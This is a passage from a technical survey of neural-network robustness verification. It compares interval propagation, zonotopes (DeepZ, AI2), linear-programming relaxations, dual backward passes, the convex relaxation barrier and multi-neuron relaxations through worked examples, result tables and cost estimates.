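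His other test used an MNIST network with 48 pooling blocks of 16 inputs each and 18 ReLUs, which have 16⁴⁸ · 2¹⁸ = 2²¹⁰ combinations of states (the paper gives 2¹⁶²). Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing pixels away from the image's border by up to 8% each could not make the network label a particular 3 as a 4. With a limit of 12%, it ran for four hours without an answer. The proof covers only one wrong label, so a full robustness certificate would need eight more proofs.

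Linear constraints can also describe regions that are not boxes. In the same test, Ehlers required the noise on neighbouring pixels to differ by at most 0.05, instead of limiting each pixel separately. This rule excludes sharp specks but allows large smooth stains, and because it is linear, it fits directly into the program. Planet proved in about nine minutes that the network would not classify the image as a 4 under this noise either.

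### A band around the sigmoid

Sigmoids have no on and off states to search over, so Lin and colleagues relax each sigmoid and rely on the linear program alone. Their verifier, RobustVerifier, takes the network's label for any one point in the region and tests whether the network gives every other point the same label. Like AI2, it doesn't check whether that label is correct.

RobustVerifier first uses interval propagation to find bounds l and u on each neuron's input. Let φ be the sigmoid and ξ the midpoint of [l, u]. The tangent at the midpoint is

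p(x) = φ(ξ) + φ′(ξ)(x − ξ).

(One of the paper's later formulas has a minus sign in place of the plus.) The remainder r(x) = φ(x) − p(x) is the error of this approximation. If r always lies between r₁ and r₂ on [l, u], the neuron's output y satisfies

φ(l) ≤ y ≤ φ(u) and p(x) + r₁ ≤ y ≤ p(x) + r₂.

The second pair of inequalities describes a sloping band around the tangent, and the first pair cuts off any part of the band outside the sigmoid's range.

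On [−1, 1], the midpoint is 0, where the sigmoid equals 0.5 and has slope 0.25. The tangent is therefore 0.5 + 0.25x. The sigmoid is never steeper than 0.25, so the remainder falls steadily from left to right, and its extreme values are at the ends:

φ(1) − p(1) ≈ 0.731 − 0.75 = −0.019, and φ(−1) − p(−1) ≈ 0.019.

The band is thus y = 0.5 + 0.25x ± 0.019, with y also restricted to [0.269, 0.731]. DeepZ's parallelogram on the same interval has a half-width of 0.034. After the cuts, Lin and colleagues' region has about half the parallelogram's area.

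The advantage remains on wide intervals. On [−5, 5] the remainder reaches 0.757 at the ends, so the band by itself is very loose. Combined with the limits on y, the band covers about 61% of the box that interval propagation uses, compared with 93% for DeepZ.

These figures assume the exact range of the remainder. Lin and colleagues compute it by interval evaluation, which can give a wider range, but don't say which formula they evaluate. On [−1, 1], subtracting the range of the tangent from the range of the sigmoid would give a useless half-width of 0.481. The standard remainder formula from calculus, with the second derivative bounded over the interval, gives 0.045, which is still wider than DeepZ's parallelogram.

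RobustVerifier also relaxes the sigmoids in the output layer, which is unnecessary. The sigmoid is increasing, so the label with the highest score also has the highest value before the activation. Comparing the pre-activation values instead would avoid one layer of approximation.

### Does the final program find the worst case?

The verifier still has to find the smallest margin within these constraints. Lin and colleagues define the correct quantity, which is the minimum, over all permitted layer values, of the smallest margin against any rival. However, the smallest of several margins is not a linear function. To obtain a linear program, they introduce a variable t and solve

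maximise t subject to (score of L) − (score of rival) ≥ t for every rival, together with the constraints on all the layers.

As printed, the program computes the best case in the region instead of the worst. It maximises over the scores as well as t, so it finds the layer values at which label L's smallest margin is largest. Maximising t would work if the scores were fixed, because the largest t that stays below every margin is the smallest margin.

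The simplest example is a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and the two outputs x and −x. The first label's margin over the second is 2x, so the network predicts the first label at x = 0.5. The worst margin in the region is −2, at x = −1, so the network is not robust. The printed program maximises t subject to 2x ≥ t and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, which gives t = 2. This would count as a proof of robustness under Lin and colleagues' criterion. The same error occurs with different values if a sigmoid is applied to both outputs.

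The error is in one half of their proof that the two programs have the same optimum. They correctly show that the largest t is at least the smallest margin, since the worst layer values satisfy the new constraints. To show that the largest t is at most the smallest margin, they argue that every margin is at least the largest t. This is true at the layer values that maximise t, but may not hold at the values that minimise the margin.

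As printed, the program would certify every region. RobustVerifier chooses L by running the network on a point in the region, so all the margins at that point are positive. The maximum of t is at least as large as the smallest of these margins, so it is always positive. Lin and colleagues probably ran a different program in their experiments, because their tool often could not determine whether an image was robust.

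The standard remedy is to solve one program per rival, minimising the score of L minus that rival's score. The smallest of these minima equals the quantity that Lin and colleagues defined, because it doesn't matter whether we minimise over rivals or over layer values first. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* uses this formulation. A dataset with 101 classes requires 100 programs. In the example, the single program minimises 2x and returns −2, so it no longer produces the false proof.

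The solver returns the layer values that produce the minimum, including an input in the region. When the proof fails, RobustVerifier runs the real network on this input. If the label changes, the input is a counterexample, and the verifier can report that the network is not robust. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

### What RobustVerifier achieved

Lin and colleagues compared RobustVerifier with two other tools that they implemented themselves. RobustLU uses interval propagation and reports a proof when the label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest. GNEVER is their generalisation of NEVER, a 2010 tool for a restricted kind of sigmoid network. They did not include DeepZ, although it already supported sigmoid networks.

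The main tests used 10,000 MNIST images. The perturbation region allowed changes of up to ε in a 5 × 5 block of pixels in the top left corner, while the other 759 pixels stayed fixed. Each hidden layer had 40 to 100 neurons. The table gives the "recognition rate", the share of images for which a tool either proved robustness or found an adversarial example.

| Layers | ε | RobustVerifier | RobustLU | GNEVER |
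|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 95.9% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 92.2% | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 87.9% | 83.9% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 79.4% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 70.6% | 65.3% | 45.7% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 50.2% |
| 7 | 0.20 | 61.3% | 43.1% | 29.1% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 50.6% | 29.0% | 27.8% |
| 9 | 0.20 | 45.9% | 33.3% | 31.6% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 34.7% | 14.2% | 12.4% |

RobustVerifier had the highest rate in every row. Its lead over interval propagation was larger on most of the deeper networks, as we would expect from a method that tracks dependence between neurons. It still left almost two thirds of the images undecided at ten layers.

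The rates count counterexamples as well as proofs of robustness, so they don't measure verified robustness. RobustLU, as described, can only prove robustness, so some of RobustVerifier's lead over it may come from images on which the network fails. The perturbations are also much easier to handle than an L∞ ball over the whole image, because they are in the top left corner, which is nearly always blank in MNIST's centred digits. The results therefore can't be compared with DeepZ's at the same ε.

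For a network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes, the region was a 3 × 3 block in one colour channel, or nine of the 3,072 input values. At ε = 0.05, RobustVerifier proved robustness for images that the other tools could not verify, but at ε = 0.1 it found many adversarial examples instead. Lin and colleagues give no success rates for this network.

The largest test used Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, with changes of up to 0.5 in a central block of 40 × 40 pixels. RobustVerifier decided more than 82% of the cases at every depth, while GNEVER's rate varied between 23% and 81%. The paper reports that these networks have at least 180,000 neurons. The inputs alone account for that number, since an image of 300 × 200 pixels with three colours has 180,000 values. The hidden layers had only 40 to 150 neurons each, so the test shows that the method can handle large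 images but provides little evidence about wide hidden layers.

Lin and colleagues ran MATLAB's linprog solver on a machine with a 3.2 GHz processor and 128 GB of memory. They report no running times, so the sizes of the networks are the paper's only evidence for its claim that the method scales.

### A later test of the sigmoid band

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) later found the band less precise than newer choices. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, they measured the largest ε that each of three tools could certify on 20 sigmoid networks, averaged over 100 images per network. RobustVerifier had the lowest average on all 20. It trailed the best tool by less than 1% on a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, but by 22% on the deepest MNIST network, where it averaged 0.0685 and VeriNet averaged 0.0882.

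VeriNet chooses lines that minimise the area between the line and the sigmoid, but Zhang and colleagues show that this doesn't always help. Their example network has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden sigmoids, whose inputs range over [−2, 2]. The lines with the smallest area give a lower bound of −0.079 on the margin, so the proof fails. The tangents at the two ends of the interval, which DeepZ uses, lie further from the curve but give a bound of 0.177, which is enough for the proof to succeed. Searching for the best lines for this particular network raises the bound to 0.307.

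Methods that propagate one upper and one lower line per neuron can use only one of these options at a time. A linear program can include them all, because each extra line adds only one inequality for its neuron. RobustVerifier could do this, and its bound would be at least as good as the best bound obtained with any one of them.

### Bounds without a solver

Solving a large linear program for every image and every rival class is slow. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, considered it impractical because they needed to compute bounds repeatedly while training a network. They used the triangle relaxation but replaced the solver with a single backward pass through the network.

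The method relies on duality. The first example of a linear program, minimising 2a + 3b subject to a + b ≥ 1 with a and b nonnegative, shows how this works. Multiplying the constraint by a number m ≥ 0 gives ma + mb ≥ m. If m is at most 2, then 2a + 3b is at least ma + mb, so m is a lower bound on the minimum. The best choice, m = 2, gives the exact minimum, but m = 1.5 still gives a valid bound of 1.5.

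The dual of a linear program seeks the best multipliers among those that are feasible, meaning they satisfy the dual's own constraints, such as m ≤ 2. Any feasible multipliers give a valid lower bound. A verifier can therefore use a quick feasible guess instead of the optimum, which loosens the bound but keeps it sound in exact arithmetic.

Wong and Kolter show that, for a ReLU network, finding feasible multipliers resembles backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. In terms of the margin, their method works like this:

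1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last layer's scores, with coefficient 1 for the label and −1 for the rival.
2. At each affine layer, substitute Wx + b to express the margin in terms of the previous layer's outputs.
3. At each ReLU that is always on, keep its coefficient. At each ReLU that is always off, set the coefficient to 0.
4. At each unstable ReLU, replace the output y with a line. If its coefficient is negative, use the upper side of the triangle, u(x − l)/(u − l). If its coefficient is positive, use αx, for any α between 0 and 1.
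5. At the input, subtract ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients from the function's value at the original image.

Step 4 never raises the margin, because it replaces y with an upper bound when y's coefficient is negative and a lower bound when it is positive. The line αx is a valid lower bound for every α in [0, 1], since it lies on or below the ReLU's graph. The values α = 0 and α = 1 give the two lower sides of the triangle.

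The example with the output 2x₁ + 3x₂ − h shows the effect of α. To bound the output from above, we minimise its negative, −2x₁ − 3x₂ + h, in which h has a positive coefficient. Replacing h with α(x₁ − x₂) gives an upper bound of 27 − α on the original output. The bound is 27 for α = 0 and exactly 26 for α = 1, and every α in between also gives a valid bound.

Wong and Kolter always use α = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side, instead of searching for the best α. In the example, α is 0.6 and the bound is 26.4, the same as DeepZ's. With this α, the backward pass multiplies positive and negative coefficients by the same number, so it is a linear function and can process many margins at once.

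The same pass supplies the bounds l and u. Wong and Kolter treat each hidden neuron as an output and compute its lower and upper bounds, layer by layer. On a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.05, the true range of one score was [1.81, 1.85]. Interval propagation gave [−11.68, 13.47], while the relaxation stayed close to the true range. The method must push a separate vector through the network for every input dimension and every unstable neuron, which they describe as the part that scales worst.

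The backward pass loses more precision on some networks than on others. Wong and Kolter found that it nearly matched the exact linear program on an MNIST classifier they had trained with their own method, but that the gap was larger for ordinary training. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* measured the gap on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, solving linear programs for all the hidden neurons as well as the margins. On an ordinarily trained network at ε = 0.02, the linear programs failed to certify 26.4% of the MNIST test images and the backward pass failed on 35.1%. On a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, at ε = 0.1, the linear programs failed on 17.2% and the backward pass on 18.3%.

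*A Convex Relaxation Barrier* extends the backward pass from ReLUs to any activation function bounded by one upper and one lower line per neuron. The band of Lin and colleagues provides such a pair, so a verifier could bound their relaxed margins without a solver. It would have to leave out the horizontal limits φ(l) and φ(u), which a linear program can use together with the band.

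## Which method gives the tighter bound

On ReLU networks, AI2 with zonotopes, DeepZ, symbolic propagation and linear programming all lose precision only at unstable neurons. How much each loses depends on the rule it applies there and the bounds l and u it has at that point.

### Areas around one ReLU

The fresh symbol used in symbolic propagation follows the same kind of rule as DeepZ's parallelogram, but with slope λ = 0. The lower side is then y = 0 and the upper side is y = u, so the rule only constrains y to [0, u].

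Other verifiers also enclose the ReLU's graph between straight lines. Except for the fresh symbol, all the rules in the table below use the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u) as the upper line, but their lower lines differ. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, groups Fast-Lin and DeepZ with Neurify, a successor to ReluVal, because all three use a lower line parallel to the chord. DeepPoly and CROWN, a 2018 verifier from the group behind Fast-Lin, instead use either y = 0 or y = x as the lower line, whichever encloses the smaller area.

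| Rule | Lower line | Area | On [−1, 1] | On [−1, 3] | On [−3, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh symbol | 0 | u(u − l) | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin, Neurify | λx, with λ = u/(u − l) | −l·u | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or x | ½·min(u, −l)·(u − l) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 0 and x together | −l·u/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The fresh symbol's region is larger than DeepZ's by an area of u². This difference is small for a neuron that is off over most of its input range, such as [−3, 1], and large for one that is mostly on. The region used by CROWN and DeepPoly is never larger in area than DeepZ's, with equality only when u = −l.

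The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Every other region in the table is convex and contains the graph, so the triangle lies inside all of them. A linear program with triangles is therefore never looser than DeepZ or symbolic propagation if it uses the same l and u for every neuron.

### The condition on l and u

Without that condition, the ranking can reverse. In the first example of interval propagation, z equals 2x₁ and ranges over [0, 2], but interval propagation gives [−1, 3]. Suppose the next step computes h = ReLU(z). DeepZ and symbolic propagation both show that z is never negative, so they set h = z and obtain the exact range [0, 2].

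A linear program that takes its bounds from interval propagation has to use the triangle for [−1, 3], whose upper side is h ≤ 0.75(z + 1). The program's equation z = 2x₁ rules out negative z, but h can still reach 0.75 at z = 0 and 2.25 at z = 2. If a later layer computes h − z, which is always 0, the program's upper bound on it is 0.75, the loosest result here even though the triangle is the tightest relaxation.

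Planet tightens its relaxation of a ReLU by first solving linear programs for the minimum and maximum of the ReLU's input, z. RobustVerifier takes its bounds from interval propagation, so the relaxation in its sigmoid version is looser than it would be with bounds from linear programs.

### A smaller area can give a looser bound

Area measures how much a rule adds around one neuron, but a proof depends on the margin. The margin often depends on a neuron's input x in other ways too, because other neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1], y is its ReLU, and the margin includes the term y − tx for some t between 0 and 1. The true minimum of y − tx is 0 for every such t.

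Each rule's lower line determines its lower bound on y − tx. DeepZ has y ≥ 0.5x, so y − tx is at least (0.5 − t)x, which can be as low as −|0.5 − t|. The lower line y = 0 gives a bound of −t, and y = x gives −(1 − t).

| t | Fresh symbol, or line y = 0 | Line y = x | DeepZ | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
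| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Neither DeepZ nor symbolic propagation always gives the tighter bound. When the margin contains only the neuron's output (t = 0), symbolic propagation's fresh symbol gives the exact bound, and DeepZ's is looser. DeepZ's bound is tighter once t exceeds 0.25, because its parallelogram preserves how y rises with x, and that part cancels with the x term in the margin.

The same reversal occurs in the second worked case for symbolic propagation. DeepZ gives a tighter range than the fresh symbol for the network's output, even though its range for the unstable neuron is looser, at [−0.6, 1.5] compared with the fresh symbol's exact [0, 1.5].

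DeepZ is also better than both lines that CROWN and DeepPoly can choose when t = 0.5, although its area is no smaller. Salman and colleagues write that CROWN and DeepPoly can achieve better verification results than Fast-Lin and DeepZ. Tests comparing DeepPoly with DeepZ support this for typical networks, but it isn't guaranteed for every network.

A verifier can also treat the slope α of the lower line as a free parameter, as the backward pass of Wong and Kolter allows. Choosing α = t makes the bound exact in every row of the table. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the current ReLU relaxation as the chord above and a lower line whose slope is optimised. It still measures a neuron's relaxation error by the area between the lines and the graph.

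However, no choice of slopes α gives a tighter bound than the linear program with the same triangles. Salman and colleagues prove that the best multipliers in the dual reach the linear program's optimum exactly, so a perfect search would match its bound.

### Where a case split beats the triangle

The areas in the table don't describe AI2, because its join depends on the whole layer. In the worked example of Gehr and colleagues, the two outputs are y₁, the ReLU of 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, and y₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃. The aim is to bound y₂ − y₁ from below. The first neuron's input ranges over [−2, 2].

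With a fresh symbol s in [0, 2] for y₁, the smallest value of y₂ − s is 1 − 2 = −1. With the triangle, y₁ is at most 1 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ − 0.25ε₃, so

y₂ − y₁ ≥ 1 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ ≥ −0.5.

This bound equals DeepZ's because only the chord affects it here. The next table adds Anderson and colleagues' small network, for which the methods rank differently.

| Method | Lower bound on y₂ − y₁ (Gehr and colleagues) | Lower bound on the margin (Anderson and colleagues) |
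|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −2 | −0.2 |
| SymBox | −1 | −0.2 |
| DeepZ | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Linear program with triangles | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| AI2 with one zonotope | 0 | 0 or lower |
| True minimum | 0 | 0.1 |

In the first column, AI2's bound is exact and tighter than the triangle relaxation's. Any other convex relaxation that involves only one neuron's input and output contains the triangle, so it can't give a tighter bound than the triangle's −0.5.

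The triangle reaches −0.5 at the noise values (−1, 1, −1). There the first neuron's input is 1, so its real output is also 1, but the chord allows 1.5. This point on the chord is a weighted average of the chord's two ends, with weight three quarters on the end where the input is 2 and one quarter on the end where it is −2. The input equals 2 only at the noise values (1, 1, −1) and −2 only at (−1, −1, 1), and y₂ is 2 at both. Averaging these two real runs with the same weights would give y₁ = 1.5 and y₂ = 2, a difference of 0.5. The triangle drops the link to y₂ and pairs y₁ = 1.5 with y₂ = 1, which no average of real runs can produce.

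Splitting on whether the first neuron is on or off preserves the relation between y₁ and y₂. When it is on, y₁ equals its input and y₂ − y₁ = 2 − ε₂ + ε₃, which is never negative. When it is off, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is at least 1, so y₂ ≥ y₁ in both cases. A linear inequality that holds in both cases also holds for every average of points from them, so a good join can preserve it. The join in this example does, but the join in the network of Anderson and colleagues adds the point that makes the proof fail.

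### What this means for the theorem on SymBox

The example of Gehr and colleagues seems to contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which ranks SymBox above zonotopes without formulas on fully connected networks. The theorem requires the input region to be a box, and it is one if we read the example's three noise symbols as network inputs, each in [−1, 1]. Yet SymBox gives −1 and the zonotope gives 0.

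The proof assumes that a zonotope's join keeps only a constant range for each unstable neuron, but the join in this example keeps the whole expression for y₁. If the join instead replaced y₁ with a new symbol, AI2 would keep only the range [−1, 2] for y₁, and its bound on y₂ − y₁ would be 1 − 2 = −1, the same as SymBox's. The theorem is correct for that join.

The theorem's second part, that SymBox and SymZono always agree on such networks, relies on the same assumption. If the join preserved relations, adding formulas to zonotopes could give a tighter enclosure than adding them to boxes.

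The journal version restricts the theorem to the zonotopes of the Apron library. AI2 used the same library, so the join in the example may be better than those AI2 usually computed.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues studied how much precision a verifier loses by using the triangle, the best relaxation of a single ReLU, for every ReLU in a network. Their general framework covers any relaxation that replaces each activation function with a convex function below it and a concave function above it. The best choice is the greatest convex function below the activation and the smallest concave function above it. For ReLU, this gives the triangle. For tanh, the boundary consists of two straight segments and parts of the tanh curve, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly.

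Salman and colleagues prove that verifiers that work with the dual of the exact problem face the same limit as verifiers that relax the problem. For ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, including max pooling with blocks that don't overlap, the best bound from the dual equals the minimum of the best relaxed problem.

For ReLU networks, the dual gives the same bound for the ReLU's graph as for the triangle around it. The dual drops each equation and adds its error, times a multiplier, to the objective. No equation then connects the neurons, so the minimisation splits into one small problem per neuron, which minimises a linear function over the activation's graph. A linear function has the same minimum on a set as on its convex hull, and the triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph.

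Salman and colleagues call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN, DeepPoly and the backward pass of Wong and Kolter. It does not apply to relaxations that use semidefinite programming or treat several neurons together. Salman and colleagues cite AI2 among the methods their framework unifies but omit it from their diagram of those methods, and the example above shows that AI2's join can give a tighter bound than the best relaxation in the framework.

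The linear programs that they compared with Wong and Kolter's backward pass solve this best relaxation in full. To measure how far the relaxation's bound is from the exact value, they also ran the integer programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which is exact but was limited to one hour per problem.

The table gives further results for the MNIST networks with two hidden layers. The "known failures" column gives the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the exact verifier found an adversarial example. The other columns give the percentage of images without a certificate.

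| Training | ε | Known failures | Exact verifier | Best relaxation | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37 | 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18 | 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.2 | 36.33 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.3 | 59.85 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

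The barrier is clearest in the fourth row, where the exact verifier certified 65.63% of the images and the best relaxation certified only 38.41%. So at least 27% of the test images are provably robust but can't be certified by any method subject to the barrier, whichever lines it uses.

The third row gives the best estimate of how much the better relaxation helps, because the exact verifier left few images undecided there. The backward pass fails to certify between 7.6 and 9.2 percentage points more images than the network really fails on. Solving the linear programs removes 3.4 of these points, or roughly 40%. Salman and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not significantly close the gap. The gain is real, but most of the error remains even with the tightest bounds the triangle relaxation allows.

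On the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the barrier has little effect. At ε = 0.3, the best relaxation differs from the exact answer by only 0.32 points, and nearly all the remaining error comes from the backward pass.

A second experiment compared the largest ε that each method could certify with the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's ε was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified one. These results are weaker evidence than the first experiment because each comes from only ten images, and because an attack can miss the smallest adversarial change, so the factors may overstate the relaxation's error.

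Besides unstable neurons and the error that builds up over layers, Salman and colleagues point to the use of separate bounds for each neuron, which discards correlations between neurons in the same layer. In the example of Gehr and colleagues, these lost correlations explain the whole error. The bounds −2 and 2 are exact, and adding the inequality y₂ ≥ y₁ between the two neurons would give the true minimum.

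### Relaxing several neurons together

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, distinguish single-neuron from multi-neuron relaxations by the variables that an inequality may contain. A single-neuron relaxation has separate constraints for each ReLU's input and output. A multi-neuron relaxation can add inequalities that involve the inputs and outputs of a whole group of ReLUs.

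For example, take two inputs a and b in [−1, 1], and let y₁ be the ReLU of a + b and y₂ the ReLU of a − b. Both neurons' inputs range over [−2, 2], so the triangle relaxations give y₁ ≤ 0.5(a + b) + 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 1. Adding these gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ a + 2, which allows a sum of 3 when a = 1. The true maximum is 2, because the sum is 2a if both neurons are on and equals a single neuron's input if only one is on. A relaxation that handles the two neurons together can include the constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.

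The first such relaxation, k-ReLU, from Singh and colleagues in 2019, considers up to k unstable neurons at a time. Its bound can be loose when an unstable neuron depends on the same inputs as a stable one. For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers a and b in [0, 1] as a + h, where h is the ReLU of b − a. The only unstable neuron is h, so k-ReLU uses the triangle relaxation, h ≤ 0.5(b − a + 1). This allows a + h to reach 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

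Mao and colleagues therefore define a stronger version, which computes the convex hull of all the layer's inputs together with up to k of its outputs. For k = 1, it includes a + h ≤ 1. It also gives the exact bound of 0 in the example of Gehr and colleagues, where k-ReLU would give −0.5. Rewriting the network doesn't help single-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

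It might seem that a large enough group would remove the error altogether. Mao and colleagues prove that it does not, even if the verifier computes the exact convex hull of every layer. Their example has two inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and a first layer that computes

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. If both first-layer neurons are on, u₁ + u₂ equals −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f is at least 1. If either neuron is off, its term alone equals 1. The true minimum of f is therefore 1.

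The layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the convex hull of its outputs contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where f is 0. The network never produces this point, but a relaxation that treats each layer separately must include it, because constraints on later layers cannot remove anything from the hull of an earlier one. The best bound such a relaxation can give is therefore 0, and the ordinary triangle relaxation achieves it here. If the margin were f − 0.5, the network would be robust, but no verifier of this kind could prove it.

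Mao and colleagues also prove that the error can exceed any given number. For certification, the size of the error matters less than the sign of the bound, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 makes the error in this example 100 times as large without changing any label. A proof needs a positive bound, and the margin f − 0.5 shows that even the sign can be wrong.

The result extends to relaxations that process any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and to sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao and colleagues call it a universal convex barrier. It is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how often ordinary trained networks contain such a pattern.

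They identify two ways to make a multi-neuron relaxation complete. One is to add a polynomial number of ReLUs to the network without changing its outputs. They prove that every continuous piecewise affine function has some ReLU network for which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds. Baader and colleagues showed that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve this for every such function.

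The other option is to divide the input region. In the example, cutting the square at x₂ = 0 leaves two halves. In the half where x₂ is not negative, the convex hull of the first layer's outputs is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2). This triangle excludes the point (1, 1), and the smallest value of f is now 2/3, at (1/3, 1). The other half is symmetric, so one cut is enough to prove that f − 0.5 is positive. Cutting each half again, where the smaller of the two neurons' inputs changes sign, gives the exact minimum of 1. Single-neuron relaxations can also become exact this way, but Mao and colleagues prove that they need more pieces in the worst case.

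Computing joint constraints for every neuron is slow, so recent work tries to find the few that help. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses a single-neuron method for most of the network, selects a small subset of neurons with a heuristic, and computes joint bounds only for those. In the examples above, one well-chosen joint constraint, such as y₂ ≥ y₁ or a + h ≤ 1, made the bound exact.

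## What each method costs in time and memory

Most of a verifier's work is multiplying by the network's weights, so counting multiplications gives a first estimate of its running time. The count depends mainly on how much information the verifier stores about each neuron.

### Counting multiplications

Running a network on one image takes m·n multiplications in an affine layer with m inputs and n outputs. Interval propagation takes 2·m·n because it computes two bounds per neuron. Propagating a zonotope with p noise symbols takes m·n·(p + 1) because the layer's weights multiply the centre and each of the p generators. In a convolutional layer, m·n is replaced by the number of nonzero entries in the weight matrix W, which is much smaller.

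Take a network with 784 pixels, four hidden layers of 500 ReLUs and ten scores. The region is an L∞ ball around an image, and 100 neurons in each hidden layer are unstable. One forward pass takes

784·500 + 3·500·500 + 500·10 = 1,147,000

multiplications, and interval propagation takes about 2.3 million.

DeepZ starts with one noise symbol per pixel and adds one per unstable neuron:

| Affine step | Noise symbols | Multiplications |
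|---|---|---|
| Pixels to layer 1 | 784 | 0.8 million |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 884 | 221 million |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 984 | 246 million |
| Layer 3 to layer 4 | 1,084 | 271 million |
| Layer 4 to scores | 1,184 | 6 million |

The first step takes little work because each pixel's expression contains only its own symbol. The total is about 745 million operations, or 650 forward passes.

A larger ε makes more neurons unstable. With 300 unstable neurons per layer instead of 100, the total rises by only 41%, to 1,050 million, because the 784 input symbols account for much of the work in either case. In a large convolutional network, the unstable neurons can far outnumber the pixels, so ε has a larger effect on the total. This fits DeepZ's times on ConvBig, which more than tripled between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

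Depth eventually has a stronger effect, because each layer adds symbols that all later layers must process. This extra work grows with the square of the number of layers. With 100 unstable neurons per layer, the added symbols outnumber the 784 input symbols after eight layers and account for more than half of the total work at about 16 layers.

Memory use also grows with the number of symbols. The last hidden layer's zonotope has 500 · 1,185 coefficients, which take 4.7 MB at eight bytes each. Storing each coefficient as an interval, as DeepZ does, doubles that. A box for the same layer takes 8 KB. A zonotope for a convolutional layer with 30,000 neurons and 10,000 symbols would need 2.4 GB at eight bytes per coefficient.

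Symbolic propagation takes a similar amount of time and memory. SymBox's formulas contain the 784 inputs and one fresh symbol per unstable neuron, but an unstable neuron's own formula is a single symbol instead of a long expression. If all the stable neurons are on, substituting the formulas takes about 540 million multiplications. Neurons that are always off reduce this number, since their formula is 0. SymZono takes longer because it also updates a zonotope.

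### Joins and linear programs

AI2 performs the same affine steps as any zonotope method, then computes meets and a join at each unstable neuron. A join combines two versions of all 500 expressions in the layer. With 784 symbols, each version has 392,500 coefficients, so 100 joins read nearly 80 million coefficients. That is less work than the next affine step, but AI2 has to compute the joins one after another.

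The general join of Ghorbal and colleagues creates a new symbol for every neuron. If each of the 100 joins also did this, one layer would add 50,000 symbols, while DeepZ adds 100. Keeping up to 64 zonotopes multiplies all this work by up to 64.

For the same network, the linear program has 4,794 variables: 784 inputs, two values for each of the 2,000 hidden neurons, and ten scores. Its constraints contain each weight once, so storing it takes little memory. The verifier solves it nine times, once per rival label. Interval propagation gives exact bounds for the first hidden layer. Tightening the bounds on the other 1,500 hidden neurons would take 3,000 more linear programs, two per neuron, though those for early layers are smaller.

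The time per linear program is harder to predict because it depends on how many steps the solver needs. A solver that took 1,000 steps and used every weight once in each would need 1.15 billion multiplications for a single program, more than DeepZ's whole analysis.

### Why the published times do not fit in one table

All the original papers except the one by Lin and colleagues give running times, but the tests differed too much to rank the methods by speed. AI2's brightening regions often let fewer than 100 pixels vary, while DeepZ's let all 784 vary. Each time reported by Yang and colleagues probably covers six regions. The papers also used different processors, networks, activation functions and time limits.

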